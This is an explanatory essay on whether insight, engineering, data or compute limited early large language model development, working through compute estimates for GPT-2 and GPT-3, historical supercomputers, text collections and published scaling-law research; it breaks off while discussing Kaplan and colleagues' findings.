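# What limited early large language model development: insight, engineering, data or compute

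## What a large language model needs, and what it means for one input to hold it back

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. A good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A large language model does this with a very big neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It is trained on a sizeable part of the public internet. Such models became widely known with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and add three-digit numbers after seeing a few examples of the task in its input, with no further training.

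Neural networks, large text collections and large computers all existed well before 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes its procedure as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the text and the length of training. This raises the question of what held the work back until then, and why most other organisations took until about 2022 to produce anything comparable. Commentators have blamed shortages of ideas, engineers, text and computing power. They disagree partly about the facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things.

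### Training a model

A model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The program takes a stretch of text, gives a probability to every possible next token at each position, and checks which token came next. It then calculates the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it most. The program uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter (each adjustable number) to lower the loss, then moves them all slightly. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

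Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* roughly describes what a model learns as its loss falls. A program guessing at random needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains look tiny. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right beats one that guesses between them by less than 0.02 bits per character. Most of a model's usefulness comes from these last small improvements, so it was hard to predict from the falling loss how useful the next improvement would be.

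Building a language model of GPT-3's size takes methods, text, computers and people who can make them work together. The main method was the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that had displaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The text came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from it, kept 570 gigabytes after filtering (about 400 billion tokens), and added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The computers were graphics processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided. To avoid running out of memory, the team split the model's layers, and even single matrix multiplications, across many processors. The GPT-3 paper credits one specialist with fast low-level code for the processors, another with the memory savings that allowed half-precision arithmetic,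 and six with tuning the clusters.

The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Claude Shannon approximates English with n-gram models, which predict from counts of short sequences |
| 1997 | The LSTM |
| 2003 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues publish an influential neural language model |
| June 2017 | The Transformer |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 |
| January 2020 | OpenAI's scaling laws for language models |
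| May 2020 | GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3 |

The largest ordinary models, which use every parameter for every token, grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For a Transformer a short formula gives it to good accuracy:

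C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the six as follows. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

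C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ operations, because they use a parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need ten years to complete them. The formula leaves out the operations the Transformer uses to compare tokens with one another, which are typically less than a tenth of the total for models of this kind.

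The same amount of compute can train models of different sizes. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) frames the choice as finding the parameter count N and token count D that give the lowest loss when 6ND equals the available compute. DeepMind made that choice very differently for two of its models. According to the table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. The formula gives nearly the same compute for both, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

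C also understates what a developer needs, because it covers only the successful run. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million in compute, and that trial runs and preliminary experiments brought the total to $49 million. Both figures are uncertain (his 90% interval for the total runs from $15 million to $130 million), but a fourfold gap between the successful run and the whole project is large enough to matter in judging who could have afforded such a project.

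### Three meanings of "insight"

People who debate whether insight held language models back may mean any of three things by "insight". *Method insight* is knowledge of a better technique, such as the Transformer. *Scaling knowledge* is knowledge of whether, and by how much, models improve when they are made larger and trained on more text. *Conviction* is confidence that a larger model will be useful, strong enough to justify spending large sums on it. A laboratory can have one without the others. For example, its researchers might know precisely how far the loss will fall with ten times the compute and still doubt that anybody will want the resulting model. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits the three separately, naming Rewon Child and Scott Gray for a variant of the Transformer, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish for predicting that a giant model would go on improving, and Ilya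 Sutskever for early advocacy of scaling such models up.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) study method insight in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing individual innovations from a model and measuring how much efficiency is lost. The blogger Dynomight is concerned mostly with scaling knowledge. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, its engineers knew the physics and everyone could see the value of succeeding. In 2000, on Dynomight's account, nobody knew what a good language model would cost, how long it would take to build or how good it would be. Scaling laws later removed some of that uncertainty. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they let a developer estimate the gain from a bigger run before paying for it.

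Gwern thought DeepMind and Google Brain lacked conviction. A few months after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern wrote that they had the hardware, the budgets and the people, but "I think they lack a vision." The same essay quotes Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling conviction "the missing piece", although he was speaking of neural networks in general. This view is compatible with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues, who could trace only a small part of the estimated gains to the innovations they tested, because a field can lack conviction while most of its new techniques add little.

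Cottier's study uses "insight" in two of these senses within a few pages. It finds that algorithmic insights, which are method insight, were not a significant bottleneck for organisations trying to match GPT-3, because most of them were public by then. Yet DeepMind and Google seemed to be held up by not having "the insight of how useful GPT-3-like models are", and of how predictably scaling improves them, which is conviction together with scaling knowledge. Someone who quoted only one of these findings could cite the study for or against the claim that insight was the bottleneck.

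Engineering capacity, meaning the people, software and practical know-how that make a large run work, also overlaps with method insight. In large runs, the loss sometimes jumps and stays high, wasting weeks of computing. Suppose an engineer, after several ruined runs, finds that capping the size of each update to the parameters cures the problem. At her laboratory, that was engineering, because it took a big cluster, some failures and a person able to diagnose them. Once she publishes it, it is a one-line technique that any student can copy, and a historian will probably classify it as a method. Brown and colleagues report a cap of this sort for GPT-3, along with a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 375 million tokens, but they don't explain where these settings came from. Gains in hardware use are also hard to classify. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress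 (v2)* (2026), imagines a company that buys more chips, sees the usable share of their peak speed drop from 60% to 40%, and has its programmers work it back up to 60%. One observer will count a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, while another will count only the added chips. Hindsight can change the classification too. In 2022 Gwern parodied critics who by then found scaling boringly obvious, "just 'engineering'". A workable rule is to call a fix insight if a rival could have reproduced it from a paragraph of text, and engineering if the rival would have had to hire someone who had done it before.

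### Finding the binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input that would have brought the result sooner if there had been more of it and the other inputs had stayed the same. Every input was necessary, so the fact that GPT-3 needed a Transformer, or a cluster, does not show which input was the constraint.

Different inputs can hold back the same model at different organisations, even at the same time. Two invented organisations in the middle of 2019 illustrate this. Both loosely hope to have a model of GPT-3's size. The first is a rich laboratory whose cluster can sustain 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough to finish the training run in about 90 days. Its managers doubt the model would be worth having and give the machines to other projects. The laboratory is limited by conviction, because doubling its cluster would not make anyone start the run, while a convincing demonstration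 could lead to the model within months. The second is a small collective whose members are certain of the model's value but have one fiftieth of the computing power, so the same run would take them more than twelve years. The collective is limited by compute, because its members don't need a demonstration, and with fifty times the computing power they could finish the run in about 90 days.

Which input is limiting also depends on the date. In 2016 the Transformer did not exist, so a large cluster would have let the collective train a large LSTM, and whether compute was the binding constraint depends on how well that model would have worked. By the end of 2020, GPT-3 had shown that training at that scale worked. That would have persuaded the laboratory's managers, but they might still have lacked staff who had kept a run of that size going. The collective would still have lacked compute. Cottier's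 findings roughly fit this pattern, with compute as the main obstacle in the cases he studied, except at DeepMind and Google.

The test works poorly when an organisation lacks both conviction and engineers. Adding only one would not speed up development, so the test identifies no binding constraint, even though the organisation needs both.

Dynomight applies a test of this kind to the whole field. Civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 took, is enough to train one that generates useful text. Dynomight asks whether they would build it with 2005's computers or wait for those of 2018, and calls the answer debatable but thinks they would do it sooner than we did. The thought experiment separates knowledge from hardware, though its answer is an intuition. The remembered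 fact provides both knowledge about scaling and conviction that it will work, so the effects of the two can't be separated. People would also still have to find the methods for themselves.

Dynomight's history also shows why "the others staying as they were" is an artificial condition. Cheaper computing let more people run experiments, and promising experiments attracted researchers and money, which led to new ideas. It is reasonable to treat the other inputs as fixed over a few months, but over fifteen years extra compute would have led to some of the insight too.

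### Why the inputs do not have percentage shares

The inputs to a large language model depend on each other, so their contributions don't simply add up and can't be meaningfully split into shares such as 60% compute and 20% insight. Kaplan and colleagues found that performance keeps improving predictably when model size and the amount of training text grow "in tandem", but that returns diminish when one grows and the other stays fixed. The value of a bigger model therefore depends on how much text there is to train it on.

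The same holds between methods and compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that some techniques save a larger factor of compute the bigger the run, and gives the change from LSTMs to Transformers as a leading case. An invented example shows what this does to shares. Suppose a new method is worth a factor of 2 on a small budget and a factor of 20 on a budget a hundred times larger. Measured by the compute the old method would need to perform as well, the four combinations come out as follows:

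| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 1 | 2 |
| Budget 100 times larger | 100 | 2,000 |

The total gain is a factor of 2,000. If the method comes first, it contributes a factor of 2 and the budget contributes a factor of 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the method then gets 9% of the credit. If the budget comes first, it contributes a factor of 100 and the method contributes a factor of 20, so the method gets 39%. Both calculations are correct. Their average is 24%, but averaging is a convention for dividing credit, and no historical evidence could confirm the result.

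Spending can be divided into shares, but these can also mislead, because an input's price is a poor guide to whether it was the one missing. In Cottier's model of an average project to build something like GPT-3, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval from 3 to 81. He notes that this figure omits the difficulty of hiring people who are good enough. He also considers a version in which talent and compute can partly replace each other. With about $2 million for compute, he estimates, a developer replicating GPT-3 would have needed skill and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failures, and about four people with two years' relevant experience between them would have been enough. The paper on scaling laws cost nothing to read from January 2020, but according to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind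 still lacked an appreciation of what it implied.

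## Whether the computers and text of earlier years were enough

Compute and text are the easiest inputs to compare with what was available in earlier years, because both can be counted. If a big enough computer and a big enough text collection existed years before GPT-3, a shortage of either cannot by itself explain why the model appeared when it did. For computers, dividing the number of operations a known model needed by the speed of an old machine gives the time that machine would have taken.

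### The BlueGene/L calculation

Dynomight did this for GPT-2 and the fastest supercomputer of 2005. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-2 took, so Dynomight collected four estimates. An unsourced claim that training ran for two days on 256 of Google's TPU chips implies 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A formula from the Chinchilla work gives 1.9 × 10²⁰, but it assumes one pass over the text, and GPT-2 made several. DeepMind used about 2.5 × 10²¹ to train a model of the same size on 14 times as much text. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) also give 2.5 × 10²¹ in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which compiles the training compute of 123 notable systems. Dynomight could not work out how they reached that figure, and settled on 10²¹ for GPT-2.

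The computer was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), an edition of the twice-yearly supercomputer ranking, it came first with 280.6 trillion operations a second on Linpack, a test program that solves a large set of linear equations. So

10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days.

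The four estimates range from 8 to 103 days. But GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken the same machine about 36 years, so a run begun in November 2005 would end in 2041.

Titan, built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory under a $97 million contract, became the world's fastest computer in November 2012.

| Machine | Linpack speed (operations per second) | Price | Time for GPT-2 | Time for GPT-3 |
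|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | $290 million | 41 days | 36 years |
| Titan, 2012 | 1.76 × 10¹⁶ | $97 million | 16 hours | 207 days |

Machine learning researchers were using almost none of this capacity. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to pre-2010 systems ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a whole training run, which BlueGene/L could perform in under a second.

### What the speed rating hides

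Few programs run as fast as Linpack. *The BlueGene/L Supercomputer* (Bhanot, Chen and colleagues, 2002) gives the machine's theoretical peak as 360 trillion operations a second, so the Linpack figure is 78% of peak. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of how much arithmetic well-known AI systems had used, assumes 33% of peak for graphics processors and 17% for ordinary processors. BlueGene/L had ordinary processors, and at 17% of peak, training GPT-2 on it would take about 189 days.

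That is probably too pessimistic for a well-tuned program. In 2006 a quantum chemistry code, which like a neural network spends much of its time multiplying matrices, ran on BlueGene/L at 207 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-2 would take 56 days. With skilled programmers, two to six months seems a fair range for one training run.

Each of the computer's 65,536 nodes had only half a gigabyte of memory. The standard way of training GPT-2 stores four numbers for each of its 1.5 billion parameters (the parameter's value, its latest correction and two running averages), which takes 24 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. One copy of the model would have had to be spread over nearly fifty nodes, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

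The nodes would also have had to communicate over slow links of 1.4 gigabits a second each. Suppose 64 nodes share a copy of the model, the machine holds 1,024 copies, and each step uses half a million tokens. The arithmetic for a step then takes about 16 seconds at Linpack speed. Averaging the corrections across all the copies adds roughly one second if the traffic is well organized. That delay is tolerable, but the nodes sharing a copy would also have to exchange results at every layer, which could easily take longer than the averaging.

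The OpenAI analysis gives another reason for caution about adding up nodes. It measures the compute used to train a single model, not the capacity of the biggest data centre, because a single training run can use only a limited number of chips efficiently. Even between 2014 and 2016, when large runs used 10 to 100 graphics processors, adding more brought diminishing returns.

Numerical precision strengthens the case that older machines were fast enough, at least for 2012. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, but neural networks train well with shorter ones. Shorter numbers didn't speed up arithmetic on BlueGene/L, but they did on Titan's graphics processors. OpenAI rates the K20, a slightly slower relative of Titan's chips, at 3.5 trillion operations a second. At that rate, Titan's 18,688 chips could together perform 65 thousand trillion operations a second, more than twice its 64-bit peak of 27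 thousand trillion. Running at a third of the higher figure, Titan would finish training GPT-3 in about 169 days, a little sooner than the estimate from its Linpack speed. If Titan lasted five years, those 169 days would account for about $9 million of its price, comparable to the $12 million that Cottier estimated for GPT-3's actual run. But nobody in 2012 was training one network on 18,688 chips, and most published results between 2012 and 2014 used between one and eight.

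Failed and preliminary runs would have added to this time. If they quadrupled the total, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, GPT-2 would have occupied BlueGene/L for between seven months and two years. Even this is optimistic, because a team in 2005 would have had no earlier models of this kind to build on, while OpenAI's team had built two smaller ones before GPT-3.

### Compute that went to other work

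DeepMind, like the national laboratories, had computers to spare. By October 2017, four months after the Transformer paper, it had trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that this training took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which Gwern compares with 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about half as much compute as GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues cite a later analysis that puts it at two thirds. The two figures don't really conflict, because OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

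*Interpreting AI compute trends*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's computing cost roughly $10 million, on hardware that may have cost $35 million. DeepMind, which had the same owner as Google, was therefore willing to spend this kind of money on a board game with no foreseeable product. But it had reason to expect success, because earlier versions had already beaten professional players.

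The comparison with AlphaGo Zero somewhat overstates how well the earlier hardware could have trained a large language model. Much of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing games, which thousands of chips can do separately with little communication. Chips that train one large language model have to exchange results constantly. DeepMind had the chips and the budget, but a cluster that worked well for self-play may not have worked well for training GPT-3.

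Google's translation system of 2016 is closer to the case in question, because it was a neural network (a deep LSTM) that learned from text. OpenAI's figure for it is 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about seven times Dynomight's figure for GPT-2. It needs some unpacking. The run that Google published used 96 graphics processors for nine days. With each rated at 8.5 trillion operations a second and working at 33% of that, the total is

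96 × (8.5 × 10¹²) × 0.33 × 777,600 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is a fifth of GPT-2. OpenAI then multiplied by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32, to allow for the version that Google put into service. That version learned from 100 to 1,000 times more data, but went through it once where the published one went through it ten times. So the true multiplier lies somewhere between 10 and 100, and OpenAI took the middle. Even a multiplier of 10 gives 2.1 × 10²¹, twice Dynomight's figure for GPT-2, although it falls slightly short of the higher estimates for that model.

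Google, then, had very probably used about as much compute to train a text model as GPT-2 took, more than two years before GPT-2 and before the Transformer was invented. Google also knew the result would be useful, because millions of people already used Google Translate and would benefit from better translations as soon as they were ready. A program that continued any text it was given had no such users.

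The growth of the largest training runs also suggests that earlier computers had spare capacity. OpenAI found that the computation used in these runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while doubling every two years, the usual pace of hardware improvement, would have produced only a 7-fold increase. Sevilla and colleagues studied more systems and found slower growth, with a doubling about every six months, but this was still much faster than hardware improved. OpenAI attributed the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Those are changes in engineering and conviction, made with chips that people could already buy.

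### Whether enough text existed, and who had it

A Dynomight reader doubted that GPT-2's training text could have been gathered in 2005. OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text from over 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. At about six bytes a word, that is roughly 7 billion words.

Google had far more than that. In 2006 its machine translation team announced a collection of one trillion words from public web pages, in a notice that KDnuggets (2006), a data-mining newsletter, reprinted. The team added that n-gram models had usually relied on "at most a few billion words". So even the ordinary collections of the time fell short of GPT-2's by only a small factor. A year later, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, described n-gram models that Google had trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, nearly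 seven times what GPT-3 would train on. (They also found that a crude, cheap method nearly caught up with a better one as the text grew.)

Researchers outside Google could not use this text in the same way, because Google released only a table of how often each short sequence of words occurred. Such a table is good for building n-gram models but useless for training a program to follow an argument down a page. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) gave everyone a common collection of actual sentences, in shuffled order. It was about a thousandth the size of the collection Google had announced seven years earlier. The paper reports fitting one of its comparison models in 50 minutes on 5,000 machines.

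Common Crawl ended Google's advantage in quantity of text. The archive was free to download by 2012, and by 2014 researchers had extracted 975 billion deduplicated tokens of English from it, more than three times the number GPT-3 was trained on. From then on, the obstacle was downloading and cleaning the text. By 2018 a small team could do this, at least for a model of GPT-2's size.

However, only part of this text was usable. Filtering for GPT-3 kept just over 1% of the Common Crawl text. If the same share of Google's 2 trillion tokens had been worth keeping, about 25 billion would have remained, which is plenty for GPT-2 but a twelfth of what GPT-3 used. This is a rough guess, because Google may already have removed much of the low-quality text. Reddit opened only in June 2005, so its users' votes could not have served as a filter that year, but Google's own ranking of web pages might have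 worked instead.

Google had enough text to train GPT-2 in 2005 or 2006, but getting enough would have been a moderate obstacle for everyone else. It is less clear that even Google had enough good text for GPT-3 that early, but by the time Titan made the computing feasible, enough text was available to anyone willing to clean it.

### The overhang argument

Forecasters call unused capacity of this kind an "overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having large amounts of hardware that can be turned over to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* applies the term to new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently than older ones. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the term has no agreed meaning, and favors defining it as the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. That definition fits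 the history of language models best, since the issue is whether anyone could have trained them sooner.

Most of the debate over overhangs concerns the future. Some people have argued for developing AI quickly so that no surplus of hardware builds up and progress stays gradual, a case that If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* calls "a pretty bad argument". Turned towards the past, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

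1. About 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a language model that writes usable text.
2. By 2005 there was a machine that could do this much arithmetic in a few months.
3. Enough text existed, and somebody had it.
4. Somebody could have paid for the machine time.
5. **So** hardware and text were not what held language models back. Insight was.

The second premise still holds for GPT-2 after the corrections. For GPT-3 it fails until about 2012, and even then it holds only with a machine the size of Titan and software that nobody had written. The third premise holds for Google, which did not own BlueGene/L. The fourth is easier to defend than it looks, because if BlueGene/L's purchase price is spread over five years, 41 days of the machine come to about $6.5 million. However, two years of it, a pessimistic estimate of what a whole project would need, come to well over $100 million.

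The main problem is the first premise, that GPT-2 needed 10²¹ FLOP. That figure assumes a Transformer, a good update rule and the other methods of 2019, several of which Dynomight lists as missing in 2005. With the methods of 2005, the same quality might have taken far more compute, and finding out how much more would require retraining the old designs. The arithmetic shows only that hardware alone would not have prevented people who already knew how to build a model of GPT-2's size from doing so in 2005.

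The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. If hardware and text were sufficient, what was missing could have been a method, but it could equally have been engineering capacity or conviction. Dynomight's own explanation is closest to conviction, since it holds that no one could justify the expense without knowing how it would turn out. Dynomight accepts that nobody had invented large language models and that Livermore cared about weapons, but thinks this leaves open why nobody had invented them and why nobody was building supercomputers for language. Dynomight compares the situation to that of the ancient Romans, who never explored the Atlantic because they had no reason to. If they had found a chest of gold in Carthage labelled as coming from an island out there, Dynomight suggests, they would plausibly have learned to build the ships.

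Even if a powerful enough computer existed, researchers might not have been able to use it to test a hunch. OpenAI estimates that the work in the original Transformer paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. BlueGene/L could have done that in about eight hours. A single one of its nodes, which is closer to what a graduate student had in 2005, would have needed 44 years at its theoretical peak. So the largest machines could have had much more compute than the work required while the people trying out new designs had far too little, and that shortage may be part of the reason the designs came late.

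GPT-3's release was a rough test of the overhang argument, because the reward for scaling was now visible. Gwern argued in 2020 that models with trillions of parameters were already well within existing budgets, and some commentators expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months. Gwern doubted that many organisations would change course, which was the better forecast for the next two years. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the largest systems had reached only 8 × 10²³ FLOP by early 2022, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Either a demonstration persuades people more slowly than Dynomight supposes, or much of the apparent surplus was never in a form that a language model could use.

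## What published research knew about scaling, 2001 to 2022

Researchers had reason to use spare computers to train a bigger model only if they expected it to be better. Published papers show roughly when they came to expect this, and how precisely. The belief that more text helps is decades older than GPT-3. The first usable forecast of how Transformers improve with scale dates from January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and nobody corrected its advice on how to divide a compute budget until March 2022.

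### More text, before large neural networks

In 1969 J. R. Pierce, an executive director at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, called for a halt to research on speech recognition. He thought computers would first need a native speaker's knowledge of the language, according to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), a conference abstract on the history of the field. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science says that a speech group at IBM gave up imitating linguistic reasoning from 1972 and worked instead by the maxim "There's no data like more data."

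IBM's methods needed a lot of computer-readable text, which was scarce in the 1970s. In *Divination Engines* (2026), the historian Xiaochang Li concludes that IBM adopted them "before there was the data to implement them" (quoted in Green's 2026 review). Li's explanation is that IBM sold computers and wanted customers to need more powerful ones. If that is right, one of the first groups to commit to data did so for business reasons, without a measured scaling curve to justify it.

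The maxim doesn't quantify the benefit of more data. Banko and Brill (2001) measured it in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* for one small task, choosing the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Ordinary text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They noted that hundreds of billions of words were online, yet researchers were still comparing methods on a million words or fewer. They trained several methods on growing portions of a billion-word collection, and accuracy was still rising at the largest portion. Gwern cites the paper as a case where "the curves cross", meaning that the method that is more accurate on a small collection becomes less accurate than its rival on a large one.

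Google's n-gram models of 2007 extended the range two-thousandfold, and the extra text nearly made up for a cruder method. Brants and colleagues stored up to 300 billion different word sequences in these models. A year later, it was a commonplace that more data helped. *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) opened with "Often more data is better data".

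None of this work showed how large a neural network should be, because an n-gram model's table of counts grows automatically with the text. The benefit also appeared in a larger product, such as a translator or a speech recogniser, in which the language model was one component. A reader in 2008 had good reason to collect more text, but no good reason to expect that a text predictor would be useful on its own.

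### Measuring neural networks, 2016 to 2019

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) describes a collection of text meant to be large enough to be realistic but small enough for any researcher to handle. Because the benchmark fixed the amount of text, researchers who used it competed on method.

Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, used it at Google Brain to compare LSTMs of different widths. They reported perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Three of their models differ only in width (the loss here is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give):

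| Width of the LSTM | Perplexity | Loss (nats per word) | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 54.1 | 3.99 | 0.82 billion |
| 1,024 | 48.2 | 3.88 | 0.82 billion |
| 2,048 | 43.7 | 3.78 | 0.83 billion |

Their best single model reached 30.0. They wrote that "size matters", and their best models were the largest that fitted into a graphics processor's memory. The best results took three weeks on 32 processors. If the processors ran at a third of peak speed, that training used roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a tenth of Dynomight's figure for GPT-2.

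Each doubling of width cut the loss by 2.5 to 3%, which looks in hindsight like a scaling law. But Jozefowicz and colleagues fitted no curve, and a plot of performance against total parameters in 2016 would have shown no clear trend. Nearly all of the 820 million parameters were in the tables that convert words to numbers and back, so the total hardly changed while the loss fell. Two older models in the same comparison, with 20 and 33 billion parameters, did worse than the LSTM of width 2,048.

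Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did fit curves. They worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and spent about 50 years of graphics-processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field they trained on portions of a data set, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model at each size. The error followed a power law,

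ε = α × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data and β is a negative number. Such a law makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For word-level language models they varied the text from 0.1% to 40% of the billion-word collection, or up to about 300 million words, and found β = −0.0656. Two quite different recurrent designs gave nearly the same slope. A better design lowered the line but did not make it steeper.

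These exponents made language look like a poor investment. With an exponent of −0.0656, halving a language model's loss takes about 39,000 times as much text. For images, where the same measure of loss had an exponent of −0.35, it takes about 7 times as many pictures. The paper concluded that language models "will require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". A manager using it to guide spending would probably have chosen images or speech.

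Two papers from September 2019 came closer to the decision that OpenAI faced. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied text and model size together. Their largest language model, a relative of the Transformer, had 41 million parameters and trained on 100 million words. The smallest versions had a 4,096th of the parameters and a 32nd of the text. In simplified form, they fitted

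loss ≈ a/n^α + b/m^β + c,

with n words, m parameters and a floor c that no model can beat. A fit to the smaller models predicted the larger ones well, with a mean error of 0.5% in one test on the 100-million-word collection.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also worked out how to reach a given loss with the least compute. Compute is proportional to m × n, so it is lowest when 1% more text would reduce the loss as much as 1% more parameters would, which happens when α × a/n^α equals β × b/m^β. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power α/(α+β). If the two exponents are equal, text and model size should grow at the same rate. They gave this result only in symbols and offered it as a way to save computation, partly for environmental reasons.

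The other paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), used Baidu's curves to estimate how much data and how large a model it would take to predict English nearly as well as possible. A word-level model would need 77 billion words and 24 billion parameters, and a character-level model 3.4 trillion characters and 146 billion parameters. The paper estimated that one pass over the text would take the word-level model about 84 years on a single chip. At the assumed speed, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-3 took. A leaner design and 2,048 chips reduced the estimated time to a week. The paper also reported that Google had said it wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

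The paper therefore described a model almost as large as GPT-3 before GPT-3 appeared. But it was written for chip designers and called for more memory to support recurrent networks. It treated the LSTM as the leading design for word-level models, although the Transformer had come out in 2017. It gave higher accuracy as the benefit of the giant model and did not discuss what else such a model might do.

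### What Kaplan and colleagues added

Kaplan and colleagues covered a far wider range than anyone before them. They varied model size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, along with the network's shape, the length of its input and the number of tokens per update. They left the word tables out of the parameter count, and the mess cleared up: models of different depths fell on a single line. With C for compute in petaflop/s-days, divided in the best way between size and text, they found

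loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

Unlike Baidu's result, this one related loss to compute, which money buys directly. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11%. The best number of parameters would grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, so the tenfold budget should go into a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped while its loss was still about 10% above its eventual level, would match that result with 65% less compute.

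Mistakes in choosing a model's size or shape would also matter little. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20% more compute, and the ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. A laboratory could therefore skip much of the usual search for a good design and build a larger version of its existing model.

Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models over more text because a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss after training on less text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." *Agentic Large Language Models* points out an apparent conflict between this advice and their scaling laws, where the exponent for text is larger than the exponent for model size (0.095 against 0.076), which seems to favour adding text.

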